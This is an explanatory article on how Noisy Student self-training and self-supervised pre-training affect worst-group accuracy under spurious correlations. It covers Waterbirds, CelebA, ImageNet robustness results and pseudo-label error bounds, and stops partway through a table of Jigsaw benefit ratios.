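# How noisy-student self-training and self-supervised pre-training affect worst-group accuracy

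## Worst-group accuracy and the two uses of unlabelled data

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group of examples where it is least accurate. Researchers report it beside average accuracy because a model can be right on almost all inputs and still be usually wrong on one recognisable kind. Labelled examples of that kind tend to be scarce, but unlabelled data is usually plentiful, and two techniques use it. In self-training, a model labels the unlabelled data and a new model trains on those labels. Noisy Student is a version of self-training that adds noise to the new model's inputs and layers during training. In self-supervised pre-training, a model learns features from unlabelled data before it trains on any labels. Researchers have proposed both techniques as ways to make models robust, but a technique can raise average accuracy without raising worst-group accuracy,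 and the evidence on whether these two raise worst-group accuracy is mixed.

### Groups, features and shifts

A group is a subset of the data, usually defined by a class and some other attribute. For example, waterbirds photographed on land form a group whose class is waterbird and whose attribute is a land background. Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. A minority group is rare in the training data, often because it breaks a correlation that holds in the rest of the data.

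Core features determine the label in every group. A bird's beak and plumage, for example, show what kind of bird it is wherever it was photographed. A spurious feature, such as the sea behind the bird, is associated with the label in the training data, but not in every group, or not in the data the model will be used on. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this distinction, treating each input as a set of core features plus a list of attributes whose frequencies can differ between training and use.

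The source data supplies the labels, and the target data is what the model will be used on. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, describes both as mixtures of domains, such as hospitals, cameras, or demographic groups mentioned in online comments. Under domain shift, which *WILDS* calls domain generalisation, the target contains domains that were absent from training, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals is used in another. Under subpopulation shift, every target domain was present in training and only the proportions change. The usual measure is average error under domain shift and error on the worst domain under subpopulation shift. Some tasks combine the two shifts. One of the benchmark's satellite datasets has test data from later years than its training data, and the goal also includes high accuracy in every region of the world.

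### The two accuracies

Write α_g for the share of group g in the data and Acc_g for the model's accuracy on that group. Then:

average accuracy = Σ_g α_g × Acc_g

worst-group accuracy = min_g Acc_g

If a group makes up 5% of the data and the model's accuracy on it falls from 80% to 70%, this lowers average accuracy by half a point (0.05 × 10). If accuracy on the other 95% rises by one point at the same time, the average has a net gain of 0.45 points. If the smaller group is the worst group, worst-group accuracy has dropped by 10 points even though the average has improved.

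Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest average accuracy possible under subpopulation shift, where the shares of the known groups change but the kind of examples within each group stays the same. If the new shares are β_g, average accuracy on the target data is Σ_g β_g × Acc_g. This sum is never below the smallest Acc_g, and it equals that value when all the target data comes from the worst group. The guarantee does not extend to a new domain, whose examples may resemble none of the groups.

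Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a model. After training more than 10,000 models, Yang and colleagues found that it trades off against other important measures, such as worst-case precision.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets. One is Waterbirds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on ocean or lake backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on forest backgrounds. The two minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water (*Just Train Twice*, 2021).

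CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The task is to identify blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The correlation between the two is unintended. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) notes that over 94% of the blond training images show women. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the shares are calculated from them.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images |
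|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
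| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

In Waterbirds, land backgrounds predict landbirds and water backgrounds predict waterbirds. The correlation in CelebA is more one-sided. People who are not blond divide almost evenly between women and men, and blond men are the only very small group. A rule that labels every man "not blond" is right for about 98% of them.

Two papers can report different average accuracies on Waterbirds for the same model, depending on how they weight the groups. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few minority-group images to measure accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. A ten-point drop in accuracy on waterbirds on land lowers this weighted average by about 0.1 points,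 but it lowers a plain average over the test images by 1.1 points.

CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men. At an accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of almost four points on a group that small, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one method beats another.

### Why ordinary training uses the background

The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary supervised training that adjusts the model to minimise its average loss on the training examples. On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly. Its average accuracy is therefore 95%, even though its accuracy on both minority groups is 0%. Only the remaining 240 images push training towards using the bird instead.

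That reason is weak, partly because backgrounds are easy to learn. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) notes the common assumption that core features are harder to learn than spurious ones. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that standard training favours spurious cues, especially simple ones.

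A large network can also fit the exceptions without learning anything general from them. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. They then added a strong penalty on large weights, so the network could no longer fit every training image, and ERM misclassified most of the minority. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

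*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent rely on a spurious feature even in easy tasks where the core feature is enough to classify every example. The paper traced this failure to two skews that a spurious correlation creates in the data. The geometric skew arises because a few minority examples are easier to fit than a great many majority ones, so the classifier with the widest margin relies partly on the spurious feature for the majority. The statistical skew causes gradient descent to pick up the spurious feature early in training and to be slow to stop using it.

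The network's internal features also come to encode the background. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to recognise coloured digits, varying how strongly colour correlated with class. The stronger the correlation, the more the last hidden layer depended on colour, even though the network was trained only to predict the digit. The core feature may still be present in such a network. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) cites a 2022 result by Kirichenko and colleagues, who restored robustness by retraining only the final layer on a small, balanced dataset. In such cases, the features that ERM learned must already have contained enough information about the core feature, but the final layer had relied on other features.

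### The standard remedy when group labels exist

If every training example carries a group label, one can train for the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the largest of the group losses:

minimise over models: max_g (average loss on group g)

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, then updates the model in proportion to those weights. The model does not need group labels at test time.

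The new objective did not reliably help on its own. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss on any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. With standard settings, group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group. Group DRO worked once the researchers also stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a strong weight penalty or by ending training early. The table gives their best results after a wider search over settings and includes upweighting (drawing examples from all groups equally often) as a simpler alternative.

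| Dataset and measure | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, while lowering average accuracy by two to four points. Simple upweighting achieves most of the worst-group gain. But both methods require someone to know in advance which attribute will cause trouble and to annotate it across the training set. Zhang and colleagues point out that such labels can be expensive, and that the groups may be unknown beforehand. Unlabelled data is attractive because using it requires neither identifying the attribute nor annotating it.

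### Labels first or labels last

In self-training, a teacher model learns from the labelled source data and then predicts a label, called a pseudo-label, for each unlabelled example. A student model trains on the pseudo-labels, normally together with the original labelled data. In Noisy Student, the student trains under harder conditions than the teacher did, such as with distorted images, with the aim of producing a better model. Self-training can harm minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, because a teacher that classifies by background will label many of them as landbirds and the student will then train on those mistakes.

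In self-supervised pre-training, an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into features, first learns a task that needs no annotation. The task may be to fill in missing words or, in contrastive pre-training, to give two altered versions of one image similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. A classifier then learns from the source labels, either by adjusting the whole network or as a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on top of frozen features. This method has no teacher whose errors could spread, but the classifier can only use the features from the first stage, which were learned without the labels.

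### What unlabelled data can and cannot supply

One use of unlabelled data is to increase coverage. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets, making each 3 to 13 times larger. The wildlife dataset gained images from 3,215 more camera traps. Rare groups grow with the rest. If Waterbirds had ten times as many photographs in the same proportions, it would include about 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56. They would still make up only 1.2% of the dataset, though, so a method that averages over all the examples would give them no more weight than before.

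Unlabelled data can also show what the target distribution looks like. Hospitals accumulate tissue slides in their normal work, and a new hospital's slides show its staining colours before a pathologist has labelled any of them. Similarly, if bird type and background are no longer correlated in the target distribution, an unlabelled sample will show this.

Unlabelled data does not show which feature the label follows. Without their labels, the Waterbirds photographs could be used to identify either birds or habitats, and if the task were to identify habitats, the bird would be the spurious feature. Only the labels distinguish the two tasks, and in the Waterbirds training set that information comes from the 240 labelled images in which bird and background disagree. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an encoder pre-trained without labels cannot use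 them to tell core features from spurious ones, as a supervised learner can.

Their experiments suggest how badly this can go. They pre-trained an encoder on the Waterbirds images with SimSiam, a self-supervised method, then fitted a linear probe on a set with equally large groups, so that the background didn't help predict the kind of bird. Worst-group accuracy was 48.3%, about the same as guessing. But this was a harsh test, because the encoder started from random weights and had fewer than 5,000 images to learn from. Average accuracy in related runs was also only 50 to 52%, so the probe could hardly identify the kind of bird from the encoder's output for any group. The result is therefore weak evidence about encoders that learn from millions of images.

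### Why a gain on shifted data may miss the worst group

Researchers often test robustness by measuring average accuracy on data from a new distribution. This average still weights each group's accuracy by its share of the data, so the worked example applies here too. A method may adapt well to a new hospital's staining and become more accurate for most patients but less accurate for a few.

The shifted test set may also leave the spurious correlation intact. On many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on source data are also more accurate on shifted data, and plain ERM often performs best. We would not expect this if relying on spurious features greatly reduced accuracy on the shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the spurious correlation in these test sets does not change in a way that harms models relying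 on it. For example, a model that relies on the background loses no accuracy on new photographs if the background still predicts the label well.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher source accuracy do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. Some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the test set. Because the method looks for reversals, we cannot infer from their sizes how often a practitioner would encounter one by chance. But the subsets were coherent in content, and some correspond to identifiable groups of patients. According to Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall diagnosis did worse on patients with pleural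 conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

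## How Noisy Student training works and what it did on ImageNet

The best-known evidence that self-training makes models robust consists of averages of this kind. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used 300 million photographs from JFT, an internal Google collection, which they treated as unlabelled by ignoring its existing labels. The classifier's accuracy rose steeply on test sets of difficult and distorted images.

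### The algorithm

1. Train a teacher on the labelled images with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.
2. Turn off the teacher's noise and use it to pseudo-label the unlabelled images, without distorting them.
3. Train a student, at least as large as the teacher, on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, with noise on.
4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

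A pseudo-label can be hard, meaning a single class, or soft, meaning a probability for every class, such as 70% waterbird and 30% landbird. Xie and colleagues mostly used soft ones. When they trained on images the teacher was unsure about, hard pseudo-labels could lower the student's accuracy, but soft ones did not.

With n labelled images x_i (labels y_i) and m unlabelled images u_j (pseudo-labels ỹ_j), the student's loss is:

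(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) + (1/m) Σ_j ℓ(ỹ_j, f(u_j))

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy and f is the student with noise applied. The formula gives the labelled and unlabelled sets equal weight, however many unlabelled images there are. In the largest training runs, though, the researchers averaged the loss over mixed batches with 14 unlabelled images for every labelled one, and later 28. Human labels therefore supplied about 7% of the terms in the average, and later about 3%, while nearly all the rest used a teacher's predictions.

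The noise takes three forms. RandAugment distorts each image with two strong, randomly chosen operations, such as shifting it or changing its contrast. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in the final layer at each training step. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random, with a probability that rises to one in five for the later layers.

The noise makes the student's task harder than the teacher's. The teacher labels a clean image, and the student must predict the same label from a distorted copy, so it learns to ignore the distortion. Dropout and stochastic depth are off when the teacher labels images, which makes it behave like an ensemble of many smaller networks. The student trains with both on, so it must match that ensemble while behaving like a single network. But none of this noise is designed to remove a spurious feature. For example, shifting a photograph of a duck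 on a lake and raising its contrast leaves the lake visible.

The student's size also matters because the student has far more data to fit than the teacher had. In knowledge distillation, an older technique, the student is usually smaller than the teacher because the aim is a faster model rather than a better one.

### Choosing the images and repeating the rounds

Many JFT images show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class. To filter these out, Xie and colleagues ran a small network over the whole collection and kept only images it labelled with confidence above 0.3. They then took the most confidently labelled images in each class, up to 130,000, and duplicated images at random in classes that had fewer to reach that number. This produced 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct. The procedure balances the classes but not the groups within each class, and selecting for confidence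 may disproportionately remove examples from minority groups.

The networks were EfficientNets, whose standard sizes range from B0, with 5.3 million parameters, to B7, with 66 million. The researchers also built a much larger version, L2, with 480 million. The first teacher was a B7 with an ImageNet accuracy of 85.0%, and its L2 student reached 87.6%. That student became the teacher for a second L2, which reached 88.1%, and a third L2 reached 88.4%. An L2 trained without the method scored 85.5%, so Noisy Student added 2.9 points, most of them in the first round. The last round also doubled the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in each batch, so repetition itself may explain little of that round's 0.3-point gain.

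Smaller networks also improved. With a single round and a teacher and student of the same size, B0 rose from 77.3% to 78.1% and B7 from 85.0% to 86.4%. Using 1/16 of the unlabelled images gave nearly the same gain as using all of them. B4 rose from 83.2% to 84.0% with the full set and to 83.9% with 1/16 of it, but only to 83.4% with 1/128.

### Why a student without noise has little to learn

Suppose the teacher gives an image the soft label q, with probability q_k for class k, and the student's prediction is p. The cross-entropy is −Σ_k q_k log p_k, and its gradient with respect to the student's raw score for class k is p_k − q_k. If the student copies the teacher exactly, p = q on every unlabelled image and the gradient is zero. (Strictly, the loss would then equal the entropy of q, its lowest possible value, rather than zero as Xie and colleagues say.) Without noise, soft pseudo-labels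 therefore push the student towards copying the teacher, including its mistakes. With noise, p comes from a distorted image and a network with parts randomly switched off, so it differs from q even when the student matches the teacher on clean images. The gradient is then not zero, and the student keeps training.

The researchers tested the effect of noise using B5 networks and one round of self-training. They removed the noise for unlabelled images but kept it for labelled ones, so that any loss of accuracy would not simply reflect overfitting to the labelled set.

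| B5 network | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any of the three kinds of noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise also on while the teacher labels | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Removing the noise eliminates the whole gain with the smaller unlabelled set and 0.8 of the 1.1 points with the larger one. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. The 0.8 points are therefore a real effect, but the remaining 0.3 are less certain. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 0.3 points come from the randomness of gradient descent, a mild form of noise. They also considered whether the noise helps only by stopping the student from memorising the pseudo-labels, but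 the training loss showed no sign of memorisation with 130 million images.

These accuracies were all measured on ordinary ImageNet images. The ablation shows that the noise makes the student more accurate on those images, but it doesn't measure how much the noise helps on distorted images, where we might expect it to matter most.

### Methods that relabel in every batch

Noisy Student keeps the same pseudo-labels for a whole round. Two other well-known methods have no separate teacher, so the model itself labels each batch of unlabelled images as it trains.

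The simpler of these is called Pseudo-Label. If q is the model's current prediction for an unlabelled image and q̂ is the most probable class, the loss on that image is:

1[max q ≥ τ] × H(q̂, q)

H is the cross-entropy, and the bracket is 1 if the model's confidence reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. In other words, the model trains to be surer of what it already predicts with confidence. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, changed one part of this. Their method takes q̂ from a weakly altered copy of the image, which it only flips or shifts slightly, and then trains the model to predict q̂ from a strongly distorted copy:

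1[max q ≥ τ] × H(q̂, p(strongly distorted copy))

FixMatch sets its confidence threshold, τ, at 0.95. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch misclassified 5.1% of test images, compared with 49.8% for Pseudo-Label. Like Noisy Student, FixMatch depends on making the model reproduce an easy prediction under harder conditions.

Xie and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that methods without a separate teacher worked less well on ImageNet. Their explanation is that a model early in training is inaccurate and unsure, and training it to agree with itself keeps it unsure. Sohn and colleagues regard FixMatch's confidence threshold as a remedy, because a model that is still unsure produces almost no pseudo-labels. A wrong pseudo-label in Noisy Student stays until the next round, whereas in FixMatch it can disappear a few batches later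 if the model improves. However, a confident mistake in FixMatch can also strengthen itself from batch to batch.

### Results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Xie and colleagues evaluated their best model on three robustness test sets. ImageNet-A consists of photographs from sites such as Flickr that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions such as blur, fog and snow to ImageNet's test images. The ImageNet-C score, mean corruption error, averages a model's error rates over the corruptions, scaled against those of AlexNet, an early network. ImageNet-P contains sequences of slightly perturbed versions of an image. Its score, the flip rate, measures how often the model's prediction changes along a sequence, also relative to AlexNet. Lower is better for both scores.

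| Measure | L2 alone | L2 with Noisy Student | ResNeXt-101 WSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet-C mean corruption error, resolution 224 | 47.5 | 30.0 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-P flip rate, resolution 224 | 27.2 | 14.2 | 27.8 |

The effect of the method is the difference between the first two columns. The paper's abstract uses different baselines (61.0%, 45.7 and 27.8), taken from the model in the last column. That model, the previous record holder, is an 829-million-parameter network trained on 3.5 billion tagged Instagram images. Using it as the baseline understates the gain on ImageNet-A as 23 points, when the gain for the same architecture is 34. The abstract also compares Noisy Student's scores at resolution 299 (28.3 and 12.2) with the older model's at 224, which makes the improvement on the other two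 sets look slightly larger than it was.

Either way, the gains are large, and Xie and colleagues called them surprising because they had not optimised the method for robustness.

### How much follows from higher ordinary accuracy

Models that do better on ordinary test images usually do better on shifted ones too, so a method can raise accuracy on shifted images without doing anything special for robustness. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure called effective robustness. They took 78 ImageNet models with standard training and plotted accuracy on a shifted test set against ordinary accuracy. After rescaling both axes, they fitted a line, β, which predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it lies above that prediction:

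ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

The 204 models tested included the L2 model with Noisy Student. Its accuracy was 7.5 points lower on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, than on the original test set. The line predicted a drop of 8.6 points, so the model's effective robustness was 1.1 points. Nearly all of its accuracy on the new photographs is therefore what we would expect from its accuracy on the original test set.

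The Noisy Student model did better on two sets of video frames, with an effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points. On these sets, a model fails if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar frames around a chosen frame. The method may have helped because the student is trained on a similar task, giving different versions of an image the same label. The sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images, but this was the only model with additional training data that combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on both.

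ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because of how its makers chose the photographs. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 get almost everything in it wrong. Above that level, Taori and colleagues found that models score at least eight points higher on ImageNet-A for each additional point on ImageNet, counting only the 200 classes that the two sets share. If Noisy Student's gain on those classes was close to its overall gain of 2.9 points, its higher ImageNet accuracy would predict at least 23 of the 34 points it gained on ImageNet-A. This is a rough estimate. ImageNet accuracy is clearly not the only influence, since L2 alone and the Instagram model are nearly equal on ImageNet but differ by 11 points on ImageNet-A.

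The large gain on ImageNet-C does not imply a similar gain under natural shifts. Across models with additional data or some robustness intervention, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models and found the same kind of line well beyond ImageNet. Semi-supervised models that used unlabelled images to classify CIFAR-10 stayed fairly close to it. The line even appeared for one worst-group measure, on satellite images, where accuracy on the worst region of the world in later years closely followed ordinary accuracy (R² = 0.984).

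We can't rely on this for every kind of group. In the simple mathematical model that Miller and colleagues use to explain the line, the shift has a random direction, unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A spurious correlation breaks that assumption, because the minority group differs from the majority in the feature that the classifier relies on. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' two ERM networks on Waterbirds had almost the same average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies differed by nearly 40 points. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant or spurious features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on source data have lower accuracy on shifted data. Incorrect pseudo-labels are a kind of noisy data, but whether they have this effect depends on which examples are mislabeled.

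### More images and familiar distortions

L2 alone was trained on 1.3 million photographs, and L2 with Noisy Student was trained on 81 million more. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of self-training from the effect of training on a wider range of images. Other models in Taori and colleagues' collection help a little in separating the two, and the table lists their effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

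| Models | Additional training images | Effective robustness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| L2 with Noisy Student | JFT, without its labels | 1.1 |
| Five other self-trained models | YFCC100M, a public photo collection | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Four other self-trained models | Instagram | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Four ResNeXt models without self-training | Instagram, with tags | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| A ResNet101 without self-training | JFT, with its labels | −0.2 |

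The Instagram models without self-training did at least as well as those with it, so self-training was not necessary for this gain. The ResNet101 shows that training on more images was not enough to produce it. The architectures differ and the gaps are about a point, so I would not rank the methods on these numbers. Taori and colleagues concluded that larger and more diverse training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and that it helped inconsistently.

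A large image collection may also contain the test distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web dataset LAION-400M and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression that ImageNet-C applies artificially. A model trained on such pictures can do well on ImageNet-C without generalising to anything new. The same may be true of a student trained on JFT.

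The noise in training raises a similar doubt. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that RandAugment changes brightness, contrast and sharpness, which overlaps slightly with ImageNet-C's corruptions. Even an inexact overlap can matter. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained models on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of ordinary distortions. Error on a test corruption tended to be lower when the nearest training distortion was closer to it in a network's feature space, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. For example, training on overlaid, shifted copies of an image helped with motion blur, because the result looks blurred. When the researchers chose new corruptions unlike the usual ones, methods designed for robustness lost much of their advantage, though some still beat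 the baseline.

This probably doesn't explain all of Noisy Student's gain on ImageNet-C. Xie and colleagues also used RandAugment for their supervised B0 to B7 baselines. If they did the same for the supervised L2, it trained with the same distortions as the student, though on far fewer images.

### Averages, attacks and groups

None of these results is broken down by group. A model with 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A, for instance, could misclassify every image in a group that made up 16% of the test set.

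ImageNet-A comes closest to a test of spurious features, since the backgrounds of some of its photographs seem to mislead models. L2 alone labelled one dragonfly a bullfrog, perhaps because of a dark lotus leaf on the water, and L2 with Noisy Student labelled it correctly. Xie and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the improvement, so it doesn't show how often the method corrects such mistakes. ImageNet-A is also not a group in the sense used here, because one older network misclassified its photographs for many different reasons. Taori and colleagues say they did not evaluate shifts in how a dataset represents demographic groups. Evidence on groups had to come from other datasets, including real-world datasets that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues later used to test Noisy Student.

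Self-training also became a defence against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to cause an error. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, gave pseudo-labels to 500,000 additional images and then trained a student to keep its predictions stable under attack. The student's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 62.5%, against 55.4% for the best comparable method without those images. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack, so the gain required an explicit training objective. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have. Both teams reasoned that a model can learn stability around an image without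 knowing its label. This does not carry over to minority groups. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which is too little to replace a water background with a land one, so a classifier that relies on the background can be perfectly stable and still misclassify every waterbird on land. The reported accuracies were also averages over all images.

### The test sets and the method in 2025 and 2026

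ImageNet-C no longer separates strong models well. Li and colleagues tested 58 models on a 16-class version of it and found that scores had levelled off. Their replacement uses distortions too artificial to be common on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. Scores on it still varied widely, and the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

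ImageNet-A is still difficult for some models. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports a mid-sized vision transformer with 82.6% accuracy on ImageNet but 21.1% on ImageNet-A. Noisy Student reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A in 2019 with a much larger network and far more images.

Recent papers still cite and build on Noisy Student. *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* (2026), a lip-reading paper, cites it alongside FixMatch as a representative way of using pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation* (2026) builds on it to outline the optic disc and cup in photographs of the retina. The unlabelled photographs come from varied imaging conditions, and the teacher is less reliable on some than on others. The standard loss gives poor pseudo-labels the same weight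 as good ones, so the student can learn to reproduce the teacher's errors.

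## How pseudo-labels treat minority groups

In the simplest case, the labelled and unlabelled data contain the same mix of groups, so a correlation that misleads the teacher also appears in the images it labels. The outcome can differ if the unlabelled data lacks the correlation or contains the groups in different proportions.

### From the teacher's mistakes to the student's

Suppose a teacher correctly labels about 60% of waterbirds on land, like Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network on its worst group. It then labels ten times as many photographs as the Waterbirds training set has, with the same group shares. About 560 of the new photographs show waterbirds on land, and the teacher labels 224 of these as landbirds. The 56 original training images of this group are all labelled correctly, so 224 of the combined 616, or 36%, have the wrong label. Nearly every label for landbirds on land is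 right. The student has many more waterbirds on land to learn from than the teacher had, but the mislabelled ones push it towards using the background.

Training on distorted copies then makes the student more confident in these mistakes, because each copy of a mislabelled waterbird raises the probability of "landbird". In methods that relabel every batch, such as FixMatch, the mistakes can reinforce themselves in a loop. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes this loop in object detectors and notes that nothing in it corrects the mistakes, because the model's own output is the only source of labels. A slowly updated teacher delays the drift but does not remove the loop.

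### An error bound for one round

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, gave this argument a mathematical form. In their analysis, a model trains to convergence on N_L labelled examples and pseudo-labels N_U others, and a new model trains on all N of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new model's error is at most:

η + s + √(2 log(4/δ) / N)

Here η is the share of wrong labels in the combined set, which is the first model's error rate multiplied by N_U/N. The term s measures how spread out the pseudo-labels are over the classes, and is negligible for hard pseudo-labels. The last term shrinks as the data grows. The bound for training on the labelled data alone has no η, but its last term is larger because it has N_L in place of N. Self-training therefore adds error from wrong labels but reduces error from limited data, and the net effect can help some groups and harm others.

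For example, if a group has 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples, with hard pseudo-labels and δ = 0.05, the additional data lowers the last term from 0.296 to 0.030, a benefit of 0.266. If the first model misclassifies 5% of the group, the wrong pseudo-labels add 0.050 to the bound. If it misclassifies 30%, they add 0.297, which is more than the benefit. The break-even error rate is about 27%, but these are upper bounds and don't predict where a real network would break even.

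The analysis also includes a matching lower bound that rests on a pessimistic assumption about the student, namely that it departs from its pseudo-labels no more often where they are wrong than where they are right. Under this assumption, the student can't be more accurate than its pseudo-labels, as long as most of them are right. Zhu and colleagues describe their one-round scenario as a worst case. In Noisy Student's ImageNet results, students outperformed teachers of the same size, which suggests that real students correct some of their teachers' mistakes. These corrections help a minority group only if they occur on its examples.

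### The benefit ratio and the groups that lost accuracy

To compare groups, Zhu and colleagues divide the gain that a group achieved by the gain that true labels would have given it:

benefit ratio = (a_semi − a_baseline) / (a_ideal − a_baseline)

The three accuracies come from semi-supervised training, from training on the labelled data alone, and from training on all the data with true labels. A ratio of 1 means the unlabelled data was as useful as labelled data, and a negative ratio means the group lost accuracy.

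The experiments covered three methods related to FixMatch (MixMatch, UDA and MixText) and five datasets. For CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, Yahoo! Answers and AG News, each class was a group. For CIFAR-100, the model learned 20 broad classes, and the groups were the 100 narrower classes inside them. For Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, the groups combined that label with the race or gender mentioned in the comment. In the main experiments all groups were the same size, so rarity could not explain why groups with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios.

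Some groups lost accuracy. With 185 labelled CIFAR-10 images (25 for each of five classes and 12 for each of the other five), MixMatch made the model worse at recognising dogs. With 150 labels, also unevenly divided, MixMatch lowered accuracy on two of the ten classes and UDA lowered it on four. The table gives the benefit ratios for race on Jigsaw, in per cent.

| Comments mentioning | Comments in full dataset | Unbalanced, 400 labels | Labelled data balanced, 400 labels | All data balanced, 400 labels | All data balanced, 800 labels |
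|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people, toxic | 466 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
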